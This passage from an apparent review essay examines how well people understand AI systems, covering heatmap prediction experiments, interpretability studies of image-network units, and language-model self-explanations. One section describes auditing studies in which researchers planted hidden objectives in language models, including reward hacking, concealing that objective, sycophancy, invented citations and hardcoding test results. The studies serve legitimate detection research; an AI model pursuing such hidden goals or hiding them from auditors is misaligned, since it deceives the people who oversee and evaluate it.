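Average accuracy was 0.066 lower with 85% correct heatmaps than with fully correct ones, but scores in both groups varied so widely that chance could have produced this difference. A non-significant result does not show that there was no drop, so Baer and colleagues ran two tests on each comparison. The first tests for any drop. The second, a non-inferiority test, checks whether the data rule out a drop of 0.10 or more, which would mean at least two extra mistakes in 20 curves.

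Both tests divide by the standard error, which measures how much the difference between two averages typically varies by chance. For this comparison it is about 0.042:

any drop: −0.066 / 0.042 ≈ −1.6

a drop of 0.10 or more: (−0.066 + 0.10) / 0.042 ≈ 0.8

The first figure would have to be below about −1.66 to show a drop, and the second would have to be above about 1.66 to rule out a large drop. Neither meets its threshold, so the comparison is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.148 lower to 0.017 higher, so mildly incorrect heatmaps may have done considerable harm or none.

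The step from 70% to 55% came out differently:

any drop: −0.019 / 0.026 ≈ −0.7

a drop of 0.10 or more: (−0.019 + 0.10) / 0.026 ≈ 3.1

The data here rule out a large drop. Since accuracy did fall significantly between 85% and 70%, Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference.

This evidence for a threshold is weak. The 70% group was already at 0.544, so a further drop of 0.10 would have taken accuracy to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. That could happen only if the heatmaps pushed people towards the wrong class, and there is no reason to expect random shifts to the left or right to do that. The first two steps, from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70%, lowered accuracy by similar amounts (0.066 and 0.081). A steady decline that stops once people are guessing would produce much the same averages as a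 threshold.

It is also unclear why the less correct heatmaps were so unhelpful. Even at 55%, the highlighted stretch covered more than half of the planted part, including its middle. Someone who already knew the rule could often have used such a heatmap. But a participant who was still looking for the rule would have seen one side of a peak and a piece of random curve next to it. She might have concluded that the AI detects rising or falling stretches. This theory would not have helped her, because the same peak would seem to fall if the highlight had moved right and rise if it had moved left, and the direction was random. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the displaced heatmaps misled people or just failed to help them.

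### Twenty-three good predictors

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two researchers independently compared all 200 descriptions with the real rule. They counted an answer as right if it mentioned local peaks or valleys, and as wrong if it named something else, such as the overall trend, how much the curve varied or where the highlighting was. They agreed on 173 answers and settled the others by discussion. For the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, the results were:

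| Description of the rule | Accuracy of at least 0.8 | Accuracy below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| right | 12 | 2 |
| wrong | 9 | 22 |
| none | 2 | 4 |

The two measures have a correlation of 0.50 when each is scored only as pass or fail. Of the 14 people who stated the rule, 12 also predicted well. But 11 of the 23 people who predicted well described a wrong rule or none.

The number of people who understood the simulated AI therefore depends on the measure. It is 23 if understanding means predicting the AI's decisions, 14 if it means stating its rule, 12 if it requires both and 25 if either is enough. The cut-off of 0.8 is also somewhat arbitrary, and the random walk may have hidden some planted peaks so well that even someone who applied the rule perfectly would have got a few curves wrong.

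The two measures agreed less when the heatmaps were 85% correct. Seventeen people stated the rule, more than in the group with perfect heatmaps, but only 8 of them reached 0.8. Knowing about peaks may be less useful when the highlighting is slightly inaccurate. Alternatively, some of the 17 may not have fully known the rule, since a brief mention of "peaks" counted as correct.

### Feeling informed by a wrong heatmap

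Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, for example about whether the explanations were complete or helped them understand how the AI works. These ratings correlated at 0.65 to 0.83 with one another, but at most 0.24 with accuracy. Answers to Schuff and colleagues' questionnaire on predictability were likewise consistent with one another but a poor guide to how well people performed.

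Many people with bad heatmaps thought they understood the AI. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how it works, as did 37% in the 55% group and 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps. But nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 15 of the 20 curves right, and only 6 of the 98 people in those two groups stated the right rule.

In the group with perfect heatmaps, the ratings correlated somewhat better with accuracy, at 0.28 to 0.43, while most of the correlations in the other groups were close to zero. Baer and colleagues suggest that self-ratings may be informative only when explanations are correct. In the 55% group, however, scores varied little more than they would have if everyone had guessed. Guessing would have given a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.112, and the actual figure was 0.125. Luck could therefore account for about (0.112 / 0.125)² ≈ 80% of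 the variance in scores, which would leave little for self-ratings to predict.

The 85% group is a better test, because its scores varied much more than guessing would explain. Even there, only the rating of how helpful the explanations were correlated noticeably with accuracy (0.25). So Baer and colleagues may be right that slightly wrong explanations make self-ratings less informative, but the evidence comes from one group of 51 people and an unplanned analysis.

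### What the other eleven had learned

The 11 people who predicted well without stating the rule may have learned it without being aware of it, which psychologists call implicit learning. *The Role of In-Group and Out-Group Facial Feedback in Implicit Rule Learning* describes the classic example, in which people memorise strings of letters that follow an artificial grammar. They become increasingly sensitive to the grammar but cannot put its rules into words.

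People can do well without being aware of a pattern, though perhaps not as well as people who have noticed it. In *A Single Paradigm for Implicit and Statistical Learning*, participants learned an invented language without instruction about its function words, which went with certain types of words. Seven participants noticed this pattern and got 80% of the trials right, while another seven noticed nothing and got 66%, which was still better than chance. The good predictors in Baer and colleagues' experiment all scored at least 80%, which seems high for purely unconscious knowledge, but the tasks are very different and seven people are too few for a firm comparison.

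Researchers have stricter criteria for unconscious knowledge than people's failure to describe what they know. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition* describes two that use people's confidence in their answers. The guessing criterion is met if people beat chance even when they say they are guessing. The zero-correlation criterion is met if they are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. To apply these, Baer and colleagues would have had to ask people how sure they were after each curve, but they asked for ratings only once, at the end.

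Alternatively, these people may have learned to use the heatmap without grasping the AI's rule. Someone could learn that certain shapes under the highlighting go with class A without asking what the shapes have in common. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, would call this enabledness (knowing how) rather than comprehension (knowing that).

A researcher could test this by removing the heatmap and making the random walk almost flat, so that everybody could see the planted part. People who had connected peaks with class A would still classify these curves correctly, but those who had only learned to match shapes under the colouring might not.

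The 11 may instead have known the rule consciously but described it badly. *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation* warns that a test may prevent people from conveying explicit knowledge, even when it readily comes to mind. Participants had no practice describing abstract curves. They might have done better if they could have picked the rule from a list or drawn a curve that the AI would put in class A.

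Difficulty with words probably doesn't account for all 11. "Peak" and "valley" are ordinary words, and 14 people in the same group conveyed the idea. Nine of the 11 also named a wrong rule, whereas someone lost for words might write something vague. If any of them said the AI goes by where the highlighting is, they cannot have been describing what they did, because the location had nothing to do with the class. They may have made up a plausible rule afterwards. In an article for Warwick Business School, Chater and Myers point out that people often do this when they explain a choice, because they have no conscious access to what led to it.

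Other wrong answers may have been nearly right. The AI usually puts a curve in class A when the highlighted part is higher than the parts on either side. A participant who noticed this might have written that the AI goes by whether the curve "goes up", and a strict marker could easily count that as a wrong answer about the trend. The published counts put all wrong rules into one category, so they do not show how many were near misses. The 11 could well be a mixture of people with tacit knowledge, people with a good method for reading heatmaps and people who worded their answers badly.

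### Six abilities and no total

Baer and colleagues do not treat the ability to predict as the whole of understanding. They rely on an account by Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, who describe understanding in terms of what a person can do. They sort the relevant abilities into six groups, which are easy to apply to the loan model:

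| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| recognising | seeing that "reject" is the decision on Carl's application |
| assessing | noticing when a rejection is unreasonable |
| predicting | saying what the model will decide about a new applicant |
| intervening | finding out what Carl has to change to get the loan, or changing how the model works |
| explaining | describing the two conditions and how they combine |
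| designing | specifying a model that meets given requirements, such as fairness |

The abilities further down the table are usually more demanding, though Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. They allow for exceptions. For example, someone who can explain how the loan model works may know too little about lending to assess its decisions. They also don't think everyone should aim for the most demanding abilities. Carl may only need to know what to change, while an auditor who has to certify that the model is fair needs to assess it and predict that it will stay fair.

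Speith and colleagues discuss two objections to their account: a person can understand something without having the abilities, perhaps because she lacks the words to explain it, and she can appear to have an ability without understanding, by repeating someone else's explanation or guessing well. They reply that repetition and lucky guesses don't count as explaining and predicting, and that researchers can detect both with a good test, in which people rephrase the explanation or make predictions about changed cases. They concede that, on more demanding philosophical accounts, tests of abilities may be only fallible signs of understanding, but they wanted a concept that researchers could use rather than a final definition.

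The reply works well for guessing, since 20 curves are enough to identify most people who guess. It is less helpful for the 11 good predictors, because the remaining disagreement is about whether someone who can predict the AI but not explain it understands it. Speith and colleagues would say that these people have one ability and lack another, or at least failed to show it. They do not say how much each ability should count.

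*In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, turns the account into a strict condition, under which a person understands something if and only if she has one or several of the abilities related to understanding. By this condition, all 25 people who could either predict well or state the rule understood the simulated AI. But recognising is also one of the abilities, so the condition, taken literally, would mean that anyone who can read the word "reject" understands the loan model. That would make the concept useless for testing explanations. Speith and colleagues are more careful, saying only that someone who understands an AI system "typically" has one or several such abilities.

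On the abilities-based account, a single score can be good as long as it measures a single ability. Someone with an accuracy of 0.95 is better at predicting the AI than someone with 0.75, and to that extent understands it better. An overall score that combined predictions with descriptions of the rule would be harder to justify. If each counted for half, a person who predicted every curve correctly but described the wrong rule would get 0.5, and so would a person who stated the rule perfectly but got every curve wrong. The two would need different help, which a researcher could see only from the separate scores.

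### Is there a rule in anyone's head?

If Myers and Chater are right that understanding is not a stored theory, the disagreement between the two measures is much less surprising. A stored rule should guide both a person's predictions and her description, so the two should normally match. If she instead improvises each answer to fit the situation, there is no particular reason to expect her to be as good at describing a pattern as she is at predicting a class.

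Human judgments are full of gaps and contradictions, which Myers and Chater take as evidence that people have no coherent theories to consult. They also point out that artificial intelligence programs that worked with explicit rules turned out to be brittle, while modern machine learning systems perform flexibly without any unified theory. In their view, language misleads people. Because we can write down rules and definitions, we assume that the mind must work with them too.

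The comparison with machine learning shows that a system can perform well without an explicit theory, but not that people do. The rule in this experiment is also very easy to store. If someone told Anna that peaks are class A and valleys are class B, she could repeat this tomorrow and apply it to a new curve, so it would be odd to deny that she had stored anything. Myers and Chater's view is more convincing for physics or medicine, where no one could write down everything a competent person relies on. The results of the 12 people who both stated the rule and predicted well are also easier to explain if they had found a rule and used it for both tasks, although the experiment cannot prove that they did.

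If Myers and Chater are right, an accuracy of 0.9 measures how well someone did on these 20 curves with this kind of heatmap, not how much of a theory she has in her head. Researchers could still use such scores, because Myers and Chater accept that one person can understand something better than another, or well enough for a given purpose. Motz and colleagues also describe understanding as more like a process than a possession. But they still hold that people build mental representations, so on their view a test score can be indirect evidence of how good a representation is.

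Myers and Chater also suggest a better test. They argue that when we say someone understands a topic better than we do, we usually mean that she can withstand sustained cross-questioning and deal with new cases. An interviewer could ask one of the nine people who named a wrong rule to apply it to a curve that it misclassifies. If she then said, "No, that one is A, because it bulges upwards", she would have shown more than her 20 predictions or her written answer did. But she might have worked it out only at that moment, with the interviewer's help.

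Such an interview would be hard to score, because each person's questions would depend on their earlier answers and a skilled interviewer would get more out of people than a clumsy one. Chater and Myers recommend similar questioning for AI systems, with changed assumptions and checks for consistency, but they warn that a capable enough system, human or artificial, could pass every check and still be unreliable in ways that matter. Interviewers who know the rule, as Baer and colleagues did, can at least choose revealing cases.

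## Inside neural networks: testing what people know about the parts

Baer and colleagues could check people's descriptions of the rule because they had planted it themselves. Nobody writes the rules of a trained neural network, so researchers have to work them out from its parts. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these parts and the computation they carry out together. Researchers in this field want to describe how the network gets from any photograph to an answer, whereas a heatmap concerns only one answer about one photograph.

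### What it would mean to understand a network

Researchers have tested units with people more than any other part of a network. In an image network, a unit is typically a small pattern detector that applies the same few weights at every position in the picture, giving one number per position. Researchers average these numbers to get the unit's activation for that picture. They hope that a high activation means one particular thing is present, such as stripes or feathers.

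*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes interpreting a network as taking it apart, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. Taking it apart is already difficult because many units are polysemantic, meaning that several unrelated things activate them. If both feathers and car wheels activate a unit, calling it a "feather detector" is wrong, even though many pictures of feathers seem to confirm that label.

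They define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network or improving its design. This covers several of the abilities that Speith and colleagues list, but not the ability to explain. Because either prediction or another practical goal is enough, an engineer who can switch off one unwanted behaviour, but can predict nothing else about the network, meets the definition. The definition also leaves open whose ability counts, so a program that reads a network's parts and predicts its outputs might qualify even if no person has learned anything.

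The requirement to use knowledge of mechanisms is hard to test, because people can sometimes predict a network's answers without it. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers start again after a maximum, like the hours on a clock. Researchers worked out only afterwards that it did this with a Fourier transform, a technique that represents numbers as combinations of waves. If such a network were trained on a 12-hour clock, anyone who can tell the time could predict its answers, such as 2 when given 9 and 5, without knowing anything about waves. The definition rightly excludes people who can only do this, but a prediction test would give them the same perfect score as the researchers who discovered the mechanism. To distinguish the two groups, a tester would have to ask about something that depends on the mechanism, such as which answers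 will go wrong if someone deletes a certain unit.

### Which picture activates the unit?

The best-known experiments on single units date from 2020 to 2024 and used image networks that are small by today's standards. Researchers at the time often depicted a unit with synthetic images, which a program makes by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. A synthetic image should contain only what activates the unit. A photograph that strongly activates a feather detector, by contrast, will usually show a whole bird, and a viewer cannot tell whether the feathers, the beak or the blue sky caused the activation.

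In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether reference images help people predict what activates a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. Participants saw images that strongly activate the unit on one side of the screen and images that activate it as little as possible on the other. They chose which of two new photographs in the middle, one from each extreme, strongly activates the unit, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

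| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| none | close to 50% |
| synthetic images | 82% |
| photographs | 92% |

Only ten people took part in this experiment, but each judged many units, and a second experiment with 23 people gave the same main result. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. When they saw one strongly activating image instead of nine of each kind, accuracy fell to 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph. People with experience of such networks did no better than laypeople.

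The researchers included the photographs only as a baseline. If they had compared the synthetic images with no images instead, 82% would have looked like a clear success for a popular and visually appealing method. Participants' opinions of the synthetic images varied too much to show whether the method worked.

### Do larger networks have clearer units?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to compare nine networks. Larger networks could be expected to do better, because a network with more units can give each pattern its own unit, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. The nine ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images.

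The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network and had 30 online workers judge each unit. They collected more than 130,000 answers and kept the 76,000 that passed their attention checks. With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network where the researchers tried them.

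So neither size nor more training data made units easier to interpret in this sense. The study was big enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points between two networks, which the researchers considered the smallest difference of practical interest, but it could have missed a difference of two or three points.

The result for a single unit is much less certain than the average for a network. If people's true success rate on a unit is 80%, the score from 30 answers has a standard error of

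√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.07

so scores of 70% and 90% would both be unsurprising. This is no problem for comparing networks, but it makes it risky to single out one unit as well understood.

### The top 0.02% of photographs

The 80% score may overstate how well people understood these units, because the photographs they had to choose between came from the two extremes of the activation range. To make 20 trials for a unit, the researchers used the 180 photographs with the highest activations as reference images and the next 20 as the ones to be identified. These 200 are the top 0.02% of a collection of roughly a million photographs. The researchers chose the weakly activating photographs from the opposite end in the same way.

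In a comparable test of the loan model, Anna would see an applicant with an enormous income and a spotless record next to one with no income and a dozen missed payments. She would pick the approved applicant every time, so her answers would not reveal whether she knows that the threshold is 30,000.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the networks with less extreme photographs. In the mildest version, people had to identify photographs from the 99th percentile, which activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the collection but less strongly than about 10,000 other photographs. Accuracy fell sharply, and it was close to guessing when the reference images were synthetic. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people had judged well in the original experiment were not reliably the easy ones in these harder versions.

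The harder version might have been unfair if a unit detects one thing in its most extreme photographs and something else in the rest. The researchers checked how activations were distributed and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes such a split less likely but does not rule it out. Photographs of feathers and of pine branches could produce overlapping ranges of activation and add up to one smooth curve, with feathers dominating only at the very top. The reference images would then correctly show people what the unit detects at the top of its range but mislead them about everything below it. Either way, a person who has seen only the extremes cannot say much about how the unit behaves on ordinary pictures, which are most of what a network processes.

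Participants also did not need to know that a network was involved, because they only had to choose which set of reference images a photograph fitted better. Their choices showed that the extreme photographs resemble one another in a way people notice. This helps explain what activates a unit, but not how the rest of the network uses the activation. It may use it to recognise birds, to rule out fish, or for hardly anything. Borowski and colleagues mention work by Morcos and colleagues suggesting that easily understood units are less important in a network than other units.

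### Replacing the participants

If the task only requires matching pictures, a program that judges how similar two pictures are should be able to do it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already rerun the human experiments with such a program.

 In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed the idea into a score for any unit. For each pair of photographs, their program calculates

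(similarity of A to the strong set − similarity of A to the weak set) − (similarity of B to the strong set − similarity of B to the weak set)

where A is the photograph that really activates the unit strongly and B is the other one. Suppose A has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating reference images and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, while B has 0.35 and 0.40. The result is 0.30 − (−0.05) = 0.35. A positive result means that the program would choose correctly. A further formula turns it into a probability of choosing correctly, and the unit's score is the average probability over 20 such pairs.

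These scores correlated at 0.80 with people's results for the same units. Because 30 answers per unit are a noisy measure, even perfect scores could have correlated at only about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick the units that should be easiest and hardest in two networks, and tested them on 236 new people. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, since the predictions came before the data.

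The program could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with paid participants. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The 2023 study, which covered only nine networks, had found no such link for photographs.

An untrained network also scored above chance. Its units depended heavily on colour, so each unit's most extreme photographs looked alike. People could presumably match these photographs even though the network contained only random weights. The score therefore measures how recognisable the extreme photographs are, not how much anyone understands about what a network has learned.

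Such substitutes also fail in some cases. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) found that people's accuracy differed clearly between three explanation methods, but an image-recognition program's accuracy on the same pictures did not. The 2024 score may have done better because it measured similarity with a program that other researchers had adjusted to match human judgments. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also compares its computed measures, such as how clearly a unit's examples share a theme, with people's judgments. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how programs now both write and score descriptions of the internal patterns of language models.

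### Finding a planted objective

People deciding whether to release a language model usually care more about unnoticed harmful tendencies than about single units. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model such a tendency. They trained it to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored, then trained it not to reveal this objective in its answers. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

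Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that such games need skilled auditors, that nobody can play again after learning the answer, and that four teams are too few to compare tools. So they replaced the teams with a language model that investigates other models, and gave it 56 models to examine. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and combined each way with weaker or stronger training against disclosure (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

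The investigator could always chat with the model and, in most conditions, had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess captured the behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
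| none | 35.5% |
| continuing raw text, with many openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| continuing an answer whose first words are fixed, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| the same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| shifting the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. Tools that examine them helped somewhat with models trained on documents when the training against disclosure was weaker, raising the investigator's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. When that training was stronger, these tools made the investigator slightly worse.

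The investigator could have evidence without knowing what it meant. One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many patterns, ideally with one meaning each. In a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, the autoencoder found patterns related to the input and output format of competitive programming. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The autoencoder was more helpful with a model that is sceptical about proposals to regulate AI. The investigator discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with the autoencoder, and in 14 with a different tool for describing activations.

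### What a planted answer makes objective

As with the planted rule in the curves, the researchers can mark a confident, plausible report as wrong. They can also give many investigators the same problem.

Scoring still takes judgment. A person or program has to decide whether "the model is too eager to please" correctly describes a planted habit of becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Investigators in *AuditBench* mistook this habit for sycophancy. The answer key is also incomplete, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the odd habits that the original model already had. An investigator may therefore report a real problem and get no credit because nobody planted it.

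Because the investigator gets ten guesses, its success rate needs a baseline, like the constant answer for Anna's predictions. An investigator could submit the same ten common worries about chatbots every time, including flattery, deference, self-promotion and invented citations, without ever talking to the model. If these matched four of the 14 behaviours (an invented figure), it would succeed with 4/14 ≈ 29% of the models, not far below the 35.5% for an investigator who can chat. Such a list would be easy to test, and its score would help readers interpret the reported success rates.

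Investigators who find 58% of the planted behaviours would find the same share of a model's real bad habits only if those were equally hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief training on a single behaviour may leave traces that make it easier to discover than a tendency that developed gradually. In their own results, success varied widely with the method of planting. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against disclosure, and 22.2% for those trained on conversations with the stronger training.

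A team can find the planted objective without knowing anything about how the model does arithmetic or why it refuses some requests. Still, the objective is an important fact about the model, and finding it may be enough to stop a release. A team that fails to find it may have learned a good deal about the model but looked in the wrong place. If a team finds the objective just by chatting with the model, it has used no knowledge of mechanisms, so by Sharkey and colleagues' definition it has not understood the model's decision-making at all. I expect a company's safety staff would find that verdict rather pedantic.

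Researchers could learn more from an audit by adding a prediction test. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and recorded how often the behaviour appeared. An auditor who has named the behaviour could predict in which such scenarios the model will show it. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor who reports that it is "too positive" would predict flattery for everybody. The test would need some scenarios with other users to reveal that she had missed the condition.

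### Five dimensions and one bottleneck

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability and finds that the field still has no standard way of evaluating its claims. Papers often report selected examples, leave out failures and omit comparisons with simple alternatives. The survey also criticizes researchers for showing how understandable their explanations are while paying less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations. Few papers in this literature test anything on people, but researchers can make an explanation look understandable without an experiment by printing a few units whose pictures look convincingly alike.

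The survey proposes to evaluate every method on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| attribution faithfulness | Do the scores given to parts match what happens when one changes those parts? |
| completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? |
| stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed or a reworded input? |
| causal validity | Are the parts necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it? |
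| human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? |

The experiments with pictures did not test causal validity. To test whether a supposed feather detector is necessary for recognising birds, a researcher replaces its activation with a reference value, such as its average, and measures how much the network's accuracy falls. If accuracy on birds falls from 90% to 60%, the necessity score is 1 − 60/90 ≈ 0.33. She also checks that accuracy on cars stays the same.

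For the human dimension, the main measure is the gain in people's predictions:

utility = share correct with the explanation − share correct without it

In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, the utility is about 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42 for photographs and 0.32 for synthetic images. With photographs from the 99th percentile instead of the extremes, synthetic images would have a utility near zero. For the network that adds hours on a clock, an explanation of the waves would also have zero utility on ordinary inputs, because people already predict every answer without it, even though the explanation is true and researchers learned something from it.

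Barez and colleagues also suggest measuring whether explanations help people repair a model's errors, and whether different people interpret the same explanation the same way. They acknowledge that their thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that results can depend on the task. They call human studies a bottleneck because such studies are slow, expensive and subjective. When presenting the framework, they name four existing benchmarks for causal validity but none for human interpretability.

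Papers are most likely to report the other four dimensions (faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity) because researchers can compute them without recruiting participants. An explanation could do well on all four and still be useless to a reader. For example, a list of 5,000 parts with the exact effect of each might do so, but nobody could use it to predict what the network will do next.

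## Language models: predicting answers from the model's own explanations

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, so its readers don't have to make sense of units and activations. But a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers therefore test whether the explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, illustrate the test with birds. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who described the alien and the word "basketball".)

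1. A model gets the question "Can eagles fly?", answers "yes" and explains that all birds can fly.
2. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, reads the question, the answer and the explanation.
3. The judge predicts the model's answer to a changed question, "Can penguins fly?" Going by the explanation, it should be "yes".
4. The researcher puts the changed question to the model and compares its real answer with the prediction.

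This is counterfactual simulation, with a changed question instead of a changed loan application. The truth about penguins doesn't matter. If the model answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has led the judge to predict the wrong answer.

An explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it is not.

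### Before and after an explanation

A judge might have made the same prediction without the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore measured people's accuracy twice:

effect of explanations = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without

Barez and colleagues later proposed the same subtraction for explanations of a network's parts.

The experiment used small networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the counterfactual test, participants saw up to 32 inputs, each with its true class, the network's prediction and an edited version, and predicted the network's output for the edited version. They then repeated the same items with an explanation of each original prediction. Half of the edits changed the network's output, so always repeating the original prediction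 would score 50%. In a separate forward test, the network was wrong on half of the items, so always giving the true class would also score 50%.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 responses. In the counterfactual test, people answered correctly about 63% of the time before they saw explanations. Showing them a similar known case raised this by 9.5 points. The other four methods raised it by 2.5 to 7.4 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Across both tests, a feature attribution method called LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 points. These were the only two significant results in 20 overlapping comparisons, and we would expect about one by chance if no method worked. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly.

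All participants saw the explanations second, so some of the gains may come from trying the same items again. A comparison group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much.

### Explanations in the model's own words

Hase and Bansal had already run the counterfactual test with people, using explanations that separate programs produced. Chen and colleagues applied it to explanations that language models write themselves. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, which require combining several facts. The models also wrote follow-up questions. For each one, three online workers inferred the model's answer from its explanation or said that the explanation didn't settle it. Excluding the unsettled questions left somewhat more than half. The score, called precision, is the share of these remaining questions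 that the model answered as people had inferred.

Precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, which Chen and colleagues consider low. It made no clear difference whether a model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. Precision also had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how plausible people found the explanation. When the researchers forced the models to defend the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect a bad explanation. But nobody made predictions without explanations, so it can't measure how much the ordinary explanations helped.

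### Twenty-eight people and a "robot"

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing comparison. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B answered StrategyQA questions and explained their answers, either step by step or afterwards. The researchers produced follow-up questions in seven ways. In three, language models wrote the questions freely. In the other four, the questions followed rules from pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people take a sentence to mean.

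The judges were two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, and 28 volunteers, most of whom often used such models. The volunteers saw only GPT-4's explanations, for 50 of the original questions. They predicted the answers of a "robot", first without its explanation and then with it. The table gives the percentage of their predictions that were correct. For comparison, it also gives the gain in percentage points when GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4's explanations on the full set of questions, averaged over both kinds of explanation.

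| Follow-up question | People, without | People, with | People's gain | GPT-4.1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 | −2 | 20 |
| written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 | 1 | 17 |
| written by Llama | 58 | 58 | 0 | 19 |
| changes an assumption ("If France had a president instead of a king...") | 36 | 40 | 4 | 22 |
| adds facts ("Given that this animal is a wild tiger...") | 76 | 82 | 6 | 1 |
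| replaces a word ("car" with "sports car") | 76 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| changes a quantity ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82 | 84 | 2 | 22 |

Each row for people covers 100 predictions, so people got 430 of 700 predictions right without explanations and 445 with them. Hong and Roth call the improvement modest and uneven and report no significance test. If each volunteer judged the same questions twice, a net gain of 15 would be significant only if fewer than about 60 of the 700 predictions had switched between right and wrong. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the explanations helped people.

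The volunteers' average confidence nevertheless rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The instructions may have contributed, because they described the explanation as the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question when it was about the original one. But the pattern is familiar from self-ratings, where people often feel they have learned more than they can show.

The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. They tended to succeed when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer inferred that few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a detail that seemed relevant but did not determine the next answer, and such details could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs,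 and a volunteer took this to mean the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

### Judges that may decline to answer

For the language models acting as judges, the gains were far larger. Averaged over all three explained models, accuracy rose by about 31 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 15 points for GPT-4.1. But these judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose "yes" or "no". For example, these are GPT-4.1's results on follow-up questions written by GPT-4, with GPT-4's step-by-step explanations:

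| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| questions on which it made a guess | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| correct, out of all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |
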